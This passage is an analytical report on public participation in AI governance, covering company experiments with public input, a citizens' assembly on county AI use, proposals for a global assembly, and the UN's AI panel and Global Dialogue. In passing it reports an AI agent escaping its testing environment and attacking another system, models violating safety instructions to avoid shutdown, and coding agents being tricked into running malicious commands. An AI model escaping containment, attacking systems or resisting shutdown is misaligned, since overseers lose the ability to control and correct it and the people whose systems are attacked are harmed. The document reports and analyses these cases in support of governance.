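| Recursive Public | Suggest priorities and principles to OpenAI | OpenAI, which had no duty to respond | Consulted |
| Collective alignment | Rank answers and give reasons that could change the Model Spec | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Included |
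| Interviews with Claude users | Describe their uses and hopes | Anthropic | Below consulted, as far as the constitution is concerned |

A low level is dishonest only if the organisers promised more, and by that standard the 2023 experiment looks worse than its place in the table suggests. Anthropic told participants that by voting they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and that it would use the rules to direct its chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic did train a chatbot on the rules, but most participants would not have pictured a small research model. Huang and colleagues were more careful in their paper, where they warned against treating the method as a substitute for public input into how a company is governed.

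OpenAI promised less, saying in advance that the grant results would not be binding. In 2025 it published its data and explained what it had refused to adopt. Publicising a disagreement with its own participants suggests that the company wanted more than good publicity. But no one outside OpenAI can appeal against a refusal, and readers can't tell how much public support it would take to change the company's mind.

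### Why the companies keep the final say

OpenAI mainly argues that its study measured what individuals wanted from single answers. A user who asks for a tailored political message benefits from it, while mass manipulation harms other voters. Participants saw one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to consider that harm. Reviewers also had to ask whether a model could reliably work out a user's intentions, which the rankings did not show.

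This is a sound reason for not turning the rankings directly into rules, but a weaker one for leaving the decision with OpenAI, because the company could have shown people the evidence about manipulation and asked them again. People who deliberate together can weigh harms to others, and organisers have tested this kind of deliberation in person and online. OpenAI concluded that larger changes need more deliberation and expert input.

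Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, reports that Amodei has raised the possibility of democratic institutions helping to shape AI constitutions. He doubted, however, that today's legislatures could manage such a technical task. Huang and colleagues' work partly supports this doubt, since even a simple instruction about scary answers had an effect that voters probably did not foresee. But a legislature could choose the aims and leave the training to engineers, as it does when it sets safety rules for aircraft.

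### A council of 100

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans. They would study AI for three months, then serve for two years. Their main task would be to choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, would check the submissions and study how models trained on them behave.

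A company would have to train a model on one of the three constitutions before selling it to the federal government. A company could ignore the council and give up those contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the same standard.

In the 2023 experiment, the Americans on Polis wrote most of the principles but had no authority over Claude. The council would have authority over federal purchases, but at first its members could only choose among constitutions drafted by other people, which later councils could amend. On the scale of participation, the council comes close to owning the decision, because the government would have to apply its choice.

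Companies could still have much influence. They would probably submit the most polished candidates, and industry experts would help write the council's training material. With three places available, a large developer might get its own constitution approved and change nothing. The signature route is a partial safeguard, although it is easier for an organised campaign to collect 100,000 signatures than for people who rarely think about AI.

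Using government contracts as the incentive also gives the government of the day a way to apply pressure. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons shows that officials may object to a developer's rules for their own reasons. The council would need protection from the officials who train and advise it as well as from the companies. It would also need a reliable way to test whether a model follows its constitution. Otherwise, a company could adopt an approved constitution and sell a model that behaves much as before.

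## Citizens' assemblies on AI

Frazier's council of 100 is only a proposal, but a smaller group of randomly selected Americans has already written AI rules for a government to consider. In May and June 2026, residents of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, spent three weekends deciding how they wanted their county's staff to use AI. They formed a citizens' assembly, often called a civic assembly in the US. Organisers of such assemblies choose members by lottery to reflect a population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Jillian Youngblood, director of Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran the assembly, knew of no earlier one on AI.

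The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use the method, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). The method's main supporters were Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat. News stories about city officials using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy helped persuade them that AI was a good subject. Nehring and Youngblood also thought people could discuss AI more openly than most subjects because the parties had not yet taken clear positions on it.

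### From 15,000 letters to 29 voters

Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses in Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 people. It delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, software called Panel then selected members at random to reflect the county's population. Each member received $500 for about 40 hours of work, and the organisers provided childcare.

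The organisers describe an assembly of 40 residents. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that Civic Genius chose 40, but only 32 came on the first day and 29 finished. More than a quarter of the places were therefore empty by the final vote, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

On the first weekend, members questioned specialists in technology and law, a former prime minister of Norway, and the head of Civic Marketplace, a company involved in public purchasing that also sponsored Greene Barrett's article. Members also saw a list of AI tools the county already used, including cameras that read licence plates and Cora, a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One member asked, "Why are we here if they're already using this?" (KNKX, *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, 2026).

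No county employee spoke to the assembly. Nehring had suggested sending IT staff, but the county executive kept them away "to protect the independence of the process". The members therefore wrote rules for people they could not question. Staff could have explained, for example, how often Cora made mistakes or which changes an existing contract ruled out, and then left before the members began to deliberate.

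On the second weekend, members acted out scenes, such as one in which someone called about a heart attack and an AI phone system failed to recognize the danger. They then wrote proposals, posted them on the walls and commented on one another's with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time. Others thought the limit should be closer to 5%.

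### Voting at 80%

On the last weekend, members edited the proposals and voted anonymously on their phones. A proposal needed 80% support, and 35 of more than 50 reached it. The main ones would require the following:

- Staff would disclose when they had used AI to answer a resident's email, and any AI system that talks to residents would identify itself immediately.
- A person would make every final decision. If an algorithm's result harmed a resident, an employee would check it and offer an appeal.
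- The county would audit its AI systems, at intervals that depended on how risky each one was.
- Residents would have legal recourse if their data leaked.
- A new oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees would classify systems by risk and plan the audits.

The oversight board may matter most in the long run. Mhindra Lukka, one of the members, pointed out that new problems would arise after the assembly ended. A permanent board could deal with them, which is close to what Guston meant by a capacity for anticipatory governance.

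If all 29 members voted, a proposal needed 24 votes, so any six people could block it. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, received 23 of 29 votes (79%) and failed by one vote. Jessica Rhodes, an elementary school worker who had joined because she was "very against AI", thought it unrealistic to make an employer keep every worker while also paying for a system that did their work.

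The one unanimous proposal would let the county use AI only where it is the best solution, after weighing matters such as accuracy and accountability. This is hard to oppose, and it leaves officials to decide what is best. The 80% rule therefore favours uncontroversial statements, as the ranking method did in Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution. The Snohomish organisers reduced this problem by including proposals with 50% to 80% support in the final report, labelled "broad support". A council member can see that most of the assembly wanted to protect jobs, even though that proposal failed.

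The organisers also limited the subject. Rhodes wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres and found the facilitators "very dismissive". Youngblood replied that they had to keep to the question the assembly was set and to things the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. Youngblood had said in January that members would "start with a blank page", and they did write their own proposals, though on a question other people had chosen.

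### The county's response

Members presented their report to the council on 8 July. The council then formally recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but this did not make any of the 35 recommendations law. Before the presentation, Mead had said that the council probably could not adopt them all, but that he would be disappointed if it simply filed them away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). Both council members were due to speak at an event about the assembly in November. The event announcement, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, describes what the assembly approved but mentions no rule that the county had adopted as a result.

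Under the original plan, the council would hold public hearings and then explain why it would or would not carry out each proposal. Without reasons for the rejections, nobody could tell whether the council had found an idea unworkable or never seriously considered it. The reasons would also help show whether the assembly changed a decision, since a council might have required AI phone systems to identify themselves even without its advice.

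The members' role counts as collaboration on the four-step scale of participation, because they wrote the options while the council kept the authority to decide. They had more influence than most participants in the EU's code of practice had, but the uses of AI they considered were much less important.

### Why an assembly is not a poll

An assembly of 40 people is too small to measure public opinion. Suppose half of a county's residents support a proposal and a pollster questions 40 residents at random. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40), or about 15 percentage points, so in 95 out of 100 such samples the poll would show support between roughly 35% and 65%. For the 29 people who finished, the margin is about 18 points. A pollster would need about 1,070 people to reduce it to 3 points.

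These figures are also too favourable because they assume that everyone selected takes part. The final lottery in Snohomish County included only people who had answered a letter. Organisers know the county's age distribution, so they can correct an excess of retired homeowners, but an excess of people with strong feelings about AI is harder to correct. A larger assembly would have a smaller margin of error but could still have this bias.

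Deliberation is meant to provide evidence of what a varied group of residents would conclude after learning about a subject and hearing one another's reasons. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that polls offer only broad indications of how the public might judge a policy. A poll could have asked Snohomish residents whether they wanted to talk to an AI system when they called the county, but it could not have led opponents of AI to consider a resident who needs a translation.

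Some members say their views changed. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI altogether, but later accepted that it could help with services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had come to help the county make the most of AI, gave more weight to its social effects by the end. These are individual accounts from people who stayed for all three weekends. To measure the effect, researchers would have to survey all the members before and after, and compare them with similar residents who did not attend.

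Youngblood also found it encouraging that different groups in the room produced similar ideas. This is weak evidence that the ideas would appeal to the wider public, because all the groups had heard the same speakers, and facilitators had moved people between tables. Two separate assemblies, with different speakers and facilitators, would be a better test. If both asked for the same oversight board, the council could be fairly sure that the idea did not come from one persuasive expert.

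### Meta's forums and Canada's assemblies

Organisers can involve many more people by holding the discussions online. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality, with help from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Meta held two more of these Community Forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people from several countries, as Landemore recounts. Both were about generative AI and covered questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long a company should keep their data.

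A random sample of 6,500 people would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If Meta's participants were spread evenly across countries, each country had about 200, which would give a margin of about 7 points per country. That is still much smaller than the 18 points for Snohomish County, and Meta's participants had discussed the subject first. Meta's forums were therefore more like a poll of informed people, while the Snohomish assembly was more like a drafting committee.

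The participants in Meta's forums had less power, because Meta chose the subjects and could decide what to do with the answers. Unless their discussions changed Meta's plans, the participants were at most consulted. Landemore thinks the forums proved that deliberation can work on a large scale, and she wants Meta to replace these "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" with a permanent institution. The forums are good evidence that a company can organise such discussions, but she gives no example of a product that Meta changed because of one.

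National assemblies can recommend new public institutions, such as a national regulator, that a county council or a company like Meta could not create. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression dealt with online speech, but some of their proposals apply directly to AI. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, they recommended a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson's office for complaints, and openness about decisions made by algorithms. National assemblies depend on governments to act on their recommendations.

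Carnegie Endowment (2026) regards small samples as a historic weakness of assemblies and proposes using AI to summarise contributions from far more people. This would reduce the sample-size problem, but it would not by itself make participants listen to people they disagree with, and the software's supplier would influence which views reached the final summary.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

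More participants would not make an assembly suitable for every decision. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance:

| Task | Example from AI | Suited to an assembly? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge values and acceptable risk | How much inconvenience to biologists a precaution against weapons justifies | Yes |
| Diagnose a technical incident | How an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment | No |
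| Respond to an emergency | Whether to shut down a model that is attacking other systems | Only by setting limits beforehand |
| Review past conduct | Whether OpenAI waited too long to tell Australia about the Medicare breach | Yes |

Diagnosis needs specialised knowledge and speed. The OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. The Snohomish assembly met on six days over five weeks, and nearly 11 months passed between the council's vote and the final recommendations. Giving an assembly the technical details of an attack could also help someone repeat it.

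An assembly can still influence an emergency by recommending in advance what officials may do. It might propose that a regulator may suspend a model for 72 hours on its own authority but needs a judge's approval to extend the suspension. Officials could then act at once, and the public would know that their powers had a limit. After the emergency, another assembly could examine whether officials had stayed within that limit. This division of labour helps with the Collingridge dilemma because nobody has to predict the particular emergency.

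Values and technical facts are harder to separate than the table suggests. The Snohomish members who argued over whether to set the error limit at 15% or 5% were judging how much risk was acceptable, but the right figure depends on what the system does. An error rate of 5% might be tolerable in a program that sorts emails but disastrous in one that sends police after a stolen car. Al Hleileh, the head of Civic Marketplace, noticed that members asked whether an AI system could be wrong in a particular case as well as on average. Experts could then have shown them what each limit would mean for each of the county's tools.

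Reviews of past conduct have a similar difficulty. To judge whether Anthropic was right to decide that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, an assembly would need to understand test results that may be dangerous to publish. If members saw only the company's summary, they would be judging Anthropic on evidence that Anthropic had selected. An independent body with full access could prepare the evidence instead. The Medicare breach would be easier to review because the dates of the delay are already public and judging them would take little technical knowledge.

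### Landemore's three-tier plan

How fast companies should develop frontier AI is partly a question of acceptable risk, so it suits a citizens' assembly. But the people who bear the risk live in every country. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made a case for governing AI through randomly selected citizens. Landemore would still prefer a worldwide process held in person over several years, but she fears there may not be time. In August 2026 she proposed starting with a faster process and improving it in three tiers.

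| Tier | What would happen | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consultation, within months | AI platforms ask people around the world what AI should and should never do, and models turn the answers into a draft | Speed and very large numbers |
| 2. Online deliberation | People discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI systems as facilitators | Human arguments that can correct the models' version |
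| 3. Assemblies and referendums | Local and national assemblies send their results to a global citizens' assembly, which can approve, amend or replace the draft | Wider representation and public authority |

Landemore thinks the United Nations would be the natural body to convene the final assembly, so that the companies that began the process would not end up owning it. If AI advanced too quickly for the later tiers, the world would at least have the first draft. The consultation would also report regional differences, such as a stronger concern with individual privacy in the West and with control of data and development in Africa and India. Methods that keep only the statements on which everyone agrees would lose these differences.

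Landemore admits that a first draft based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion and kept the constitutions. The comparison supports starting with an imperfect draft, but the correction often took more than a century. Even a platform with a billion users reaches only about an eighth of the world's population. People without internet access would have to wait for the third tier, which is the slowest and the most likely to run out of time.

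The first draft could also influence everything that follows, because people who edit a document usually begin with the questions its author thought important. If the first consultation asked what AI should do for its users, later participants might spend little time on whether companies should build more powerful systems at all. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which might leave a record of rejected positions, but she accepts that a few companies would still control those models. Letting some second-tier groups start without the draft, to see whether they raised the same issues, would be a stronger safeguard.

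Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes less centralised designs. One is a network of local discussions that would follow a common method, seek changes in their own areas and contribute to a global report. Another is an expert group with money to commission work from existing assemblies, for example by asking a permanent climate assembly to consider the environmental effects of AI. That would have suited Rhodes and her colleagues in Snohomish County, whose concerns fell outside the remit.

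### An assembly to set the pace

In September 2026, soon after the leaders of several AI companies had called for slower development, Landemore and Tang proposed a more specific role for the global assembly, which was to help set the pace of frontier AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang describe a race among AI companies within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials resist binding rules by arguing that China will win if they slow down. Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, so they propose assuring each side that the others will cooperate. That requires a way to check what each company is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators could do the checking, and the assembly would be the witness.

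In the two-company example from the discussion of who can overrule a developer, trust could sustain such an agreement. With more companies, each needs much more trust. Suppose that restraint is worth 10 to a company if every other company also holds back, and 0 if even one races. A company that races gets 4 whatever the others do. Let *q* be the chance that all the others hold back. Restraint is then worth 10*q* on average, so it is the better choice when 10*q* is more than 4, that is, when *q* is above 40%.

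That requires more trust in each company than it may seem, because *q* is the chance that all the others hold back. With five companies, if the other four decide independently and each holds back with probability *p*, then *q* is *p*⁴. For *p*⁴ to exceed 0.4, *p* must be above about 80%.

| Number of companies | Trust that each needs in every other company |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 80% |
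| 10 | 90% |

The race between countries raises the level of trust required even further. Suppose the five companies are American and also need China to hold back, which they think has a 60% chance of happening. The chance that everyone else holds back is now 0.6 × *p*⁴, so each company must believe that each of the other four is about 90% likely to hold back. If they put China's chance below 40%, even perfect trust among the American companies isn't enough. This supports Landemore and Tang's view that the two races have to be dealt with together.

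The calculation also shows how a trusted assembly might help. If each company thought each of the others was 70% likely to hold back, the chance that all four others would do so would be 24%, and racing would be better. If reports from a trusted witness raised the 70% to 85%, the chance would be 52%, and restraint would be worth 5.2, compared with 4 for racing. A well-known public decision could also give every company the same limit and starting date, so that their choices were no longer independent. In the extreme case, where the others would either all hold back or all race, a 40% chance that they would hold back would be enough to justify restraint, however many companies there were.

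These benefits depend on whether companies and governments would trust the assembly. Choosing members by lottery makes it hard for any one company to pack the assembly, but someone still has to run the lottery, choose the experts and provide the evidence. The Chinese government might distrust an assembly that American foundations paid for, and the American government might distrust one that met under a UN agency. An inspectorate with staff from both countries might reassure them more, but it couldn't tell them how much risk people with no stake in the race consider acceptable.

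### If racing pays more than restraint

Now suppose a company gets 12 if it races while all the others hold back, perhaps because it captures most of the market. It still gets 4 if another company races too. Racing is now worth 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 8*q* + 4, while restraint is still worth 10*q*. Racing is better even if *q* is 100%, so inspection alone can't help, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

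How much trust the companies would need then depends on the size of the penalty for racing.

| Penalty for racing | When restraint is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | Never |
| 3 | If the chance that all the others hold back is above 50% |
| More than 4 | Always |

With a penalty of 3, racing is worth 8*q* + 1, so restraint is better once *q* exceeds one half. A moderate penalty is therefore enough if inspection also gives companies good reason to trust one another.

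Eight days before the essay with Landemore appeared, Tang (2026) had put more weight on binding rules in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, warning that under voluntary promises, "whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead". Tang compared AI with the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, which companies replaced only after an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, set a date for ending their use. The two essays are compatible if the rules mainly reassure companies that their rivals will stop too. But the Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that refused to join by restricting trade with them.

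### Who would enforce a global decision

Someone who prefers local government could object that a global assembly would have nobody to carry out its decisions. If the Snohomish council adopts the rule on AI phone systems, it can apply the rule to county departments, and residents can vote against council members who ignore it. There is no world government to order Anthropic or a Chinese company to stop training a model. On this view, the money and effort would do more good in county and national assemblies, where participants can see whether anyone acted on their advice.

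Landemore replies that a global constitution for AI could have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments and campaigners appeal to it, and countries that violate it damage their reputations. She adds that those who refused to cooperate on AI could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips or computing power. She concedes that many governments that signed the declaration violate it every day.

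The comparison with human rights fits poorly with her timetable. She says the declaration gained its influence over decades, but she proposes an online consultation because the world may not have even a few years. The threat to withhold chips could work much sooner, and in the example it might well exceed the penalty of 2 or 4 points. But the assembly would have no chips to withhold, because a few governments control the supply. The most important of them, the United States, is home to most of the companies that the assembly would want to slow down.

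Local assemblies have limits too. Snohomish County can require its staff to disclose their use of AI, but it has no say over how quickly a company in San Francisco builds the next model, even though county residents would share the consequences of a mistake. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate change as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring public deliberation into international AI governance, wants to combine community assemblies with global ones. Participants could then press their own governments, which can pass laws and the assembly cannot, to adopt a global recommendation.

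## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Landemore wants the United Nations to convene a global citizens' assembly on AI. The UN has created two bodies on AI, neither of which has seats for ordinary citizens. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about the technology. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and other organisations discuss how to govern it. Neither body can make rules, inspect a company or stop a model.

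In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members agreed to set up the scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. They settled the details in August 2025 in a General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Panel must publish one report a year and present it at the Dialogue. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so they cannot take up the limits on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed.

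### Choosing 40 experts

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, ran an open call for experts and proposed 40, whom the General Assembly appointed for three years. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also helped lead the drafting of the EU code, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

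Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) had only encouraged candidates to disclose these interests. The final resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, so outsiders may be unable to check them. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.

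The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big US technology companies. Ukraine had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, citing close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Panel has named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

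### Scientific independence and political acceptance

A scientific panel that advises governments needs them to accept its findings, and they may do so more readily if they have had a chance to soften them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) handles this by giving governments a formal role in defining its questions, reviewing its drafts and approving its summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. This makes the findings harder for a government to disown, but the procedure is slow, and disputes over climate policy have made approval increasingly difficult.

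The International AI Safety Report is a separate project started by the British government. DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had 100 expert authors, including nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. (DSIT is Britain's science and technology ministry.) Bengio chairs the project, and in the interim edition, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the chair had ultimate responsibility for the text.

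| | UN Panel on AI | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Scientists, working with government-appointed leadership bodies | About 100 experts, some nominated by governments |
| Governments' influence on the text | They can give their views up to twice a year | They review drafts and approve the summaries | They nominate some of the experts |
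| Who settles the final text | The Panel's members, by "broad consensus" | Governments and scientists together, for the summaries | The chair |
| Time between main reports | One year | Six to seven years | About one year |

Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that these countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and have more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed working methods either, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the Panel's rules of procedure open.

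When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, Britain urged them to agree on how they would weigh evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure. The Panel's account of how it wrote its first report covers the number of meetings but not how members resolved disagreements.

The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US had let the founding resolution pass by consensus six months earlier, but now called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach". The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quotes the US delegate: "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". She also complained that the selection of members was not transparent.

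Publishing the disclosures and the reasons for each choice would help answer the complaint about transparency. The complaint about authority is harder to understand, because the resolution gives neither body any authority over a country or a company. The Panel's independence from governments has not won over the United States, which has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters. Government approval would probably not have done so either, and it would have given any opponent a way to delay the reports. The UN's choice seems better for a technology that changes this quickly.

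### The preliminary report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report covers seven domains.

| Domain | One of the main findings |
|---|---|
| The science of AI and where it is heading | The length of some software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months |
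| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for a specific task brings measurable gains where there are trained staff and good infrastructure |
| The economy | Firms must also invest in skills, data and new ways of working before productivity rises |
| Security, systems and the environment | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
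| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims from models tuned to persuade were as convincing as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Chatbots for mental health have spread far ahead of evidence that they are safe |
| Management and governance | There are over 40 types of governance instrument, but organisations rarely measure whether they work |

An experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Türkiye shows why the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) attaches conditions to most of the benefits. While practising mathematics, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with a tutoring program that gave hints and led them through the steps did 127% better. In a later test, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed, apparently because they had relied on it for answers. The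 tutoring program's hints greatly reduced this problem.

The Panel also found that people in much of the world use AI designed and tested for English speakers. One translation program turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a Tigrinya sentence about intravenous insecticides. Seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Models also produce unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data, so a safeguard that passes a developer's tests in English may fail in those languages.

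Most of the disagreements the Panel describes are between studies. Some economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but some of the difference may arise because the American figure covers only young workers.

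The findings on biological weapons are also uncertain. According to the Panel, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous organisms, but scientists still understand the actual risk poorly. The laboratory trial in which language models did not significantly help novices is more consistent with that uncertainty than with the claim that AI is lowering the expertise needed.

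Disagreements among the 40 members are harder to find. The Panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point, so a government can't tell whether all the experts accept the warning about losing control of AI agents or several doubt it. The Panel could give ministers more information, without recommending anything, by listing the disputed findings and the number of members on each side.

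### The evidence dilemma

The Panel's central difficulty is what it calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma but puts more emphasis on how slowly evidence arrives. The Panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for the idea, and the two reports share a chair, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate projects would be.

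The Panel's job is to assess existing research, so it will usually learn of incidents late. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal had already happened when the Panel published its report, but OpenAI did not record it until August. The Panel could cite laboratory tests in which models violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but it had no way of knowing about the breach.

Its measurements also become outdated quickly. The highest score it reports on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions in many subjects, is 45%. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, although that model could use tools.

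The resolution does not allow the Panel to prescribe policy, but it does describe several ways to get evidence sooner:

- Evaluators could have models carry out tasks in changing environments, because a model may have memorised the answers to a published test. Such environments cost more to build than a quiz, and few organisations have paid for them.
- Researchers could look for deception in a model's internal activity. Outsiders would need much deeper access to commercial models than they usually have.
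- Developers and governments could keep watching a system after release, through incident reports, users' accounts and anonymised data on how people use it. Developers have no common standard for sharing such data while protecting privacy.

The Panel contrasts the independent testing of medicines and aircraft with AI safety assurance, which depends largely on "developer goodwill". It also wants incident reporting and liability rules to make clear who controlled an AI agent when it caused harm.

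Most of these measures would produce evidence sooner, but they are less help to a minister who must decide now. The most useful guidance for such decisions is in the Panel's discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Because nobody can recall these models after release, researchers want thorough testing beforehand, which fits Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions.

However, a long delay would do the most harm to countries that can't build their own models. Downloadable models let a country keep sensitive data at home and continue using a system even if relations with its supplier break down.

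Guterres can be more direct than the Panel. At the launch, UN News (2026) reported, he told governments, "do not wait."

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It was partly meant to include countries left out of other discussions. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major talks on AI governance.

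Attendance figures vary widely. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), the record of a meeting held the next day, reports about 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, puts the figure above 4,200. Some of these totals may include people who registered but did not attend. If CADE's count of delegations is right, about 30 of the UN's 193 members sent none, though CADE does not name them.

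Governments, companies, universities and civil society groups could all speak, but the United Nations required speakers in the thematic discussions to sign up beforehand. An organisation that wanted to co-chair one of these discussions had to put forward a senior representative. Individuals could send written comments during the preparations, and IT-Online reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 submissions in all. Civil society groups sent the largest share.

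Governments were the only group to make capacity-building their top priority in the submissions. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need for AI.

The co-chairs published a summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
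- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines which countries can develop and govern AI, so closing these gaps needs sustained investment.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these points commits anyone to a test, a deadline or a payment. Agreement on human rights may also be weaker than the summary suggests. Lawyers writing for EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements by Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights. The lawyers thought real commitments were most likely on universal access to AI and the ability to govern it. They found very little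 in the statements about where countries could deal with threats to peace or security.

### A forum without rules

In January, the Center on International Cooperation at New York University had warned against "two days of scripted national statements" in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). It wanted the first two Dialogues to deliver six results, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. At the meeting on 8 July, discussion groups concluded that such forums had let people exchange views but had not shown how those views affected the outcome. Participants also wanted agreed "red lines" (uses of AI that governments would ban or suspend) and duties on developers to keep their systems controllable. Some objected to waiting for scientific consensus when human rights and public interest groups had already documented harm.

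Critics say the Dialogue lets governments appear to act on AI while putting off rules. Its defenders reply that countries can't write common rules until they have a shared account of the problem. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them. A smaller group could agree faster, but its rules would reflect the concerns of the countries that wrote them. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

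The defence is convincing for a country such as Ethiopia, which can use the forum to press for better testing in its languages. It is much weaker for the race to build frontier AI. A few companies in the United States and China could slow that race, but the US government has rejected the forum. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Wyckoff, 2026) also describes China's ambition to build an alternative set of institutions for AI governance.

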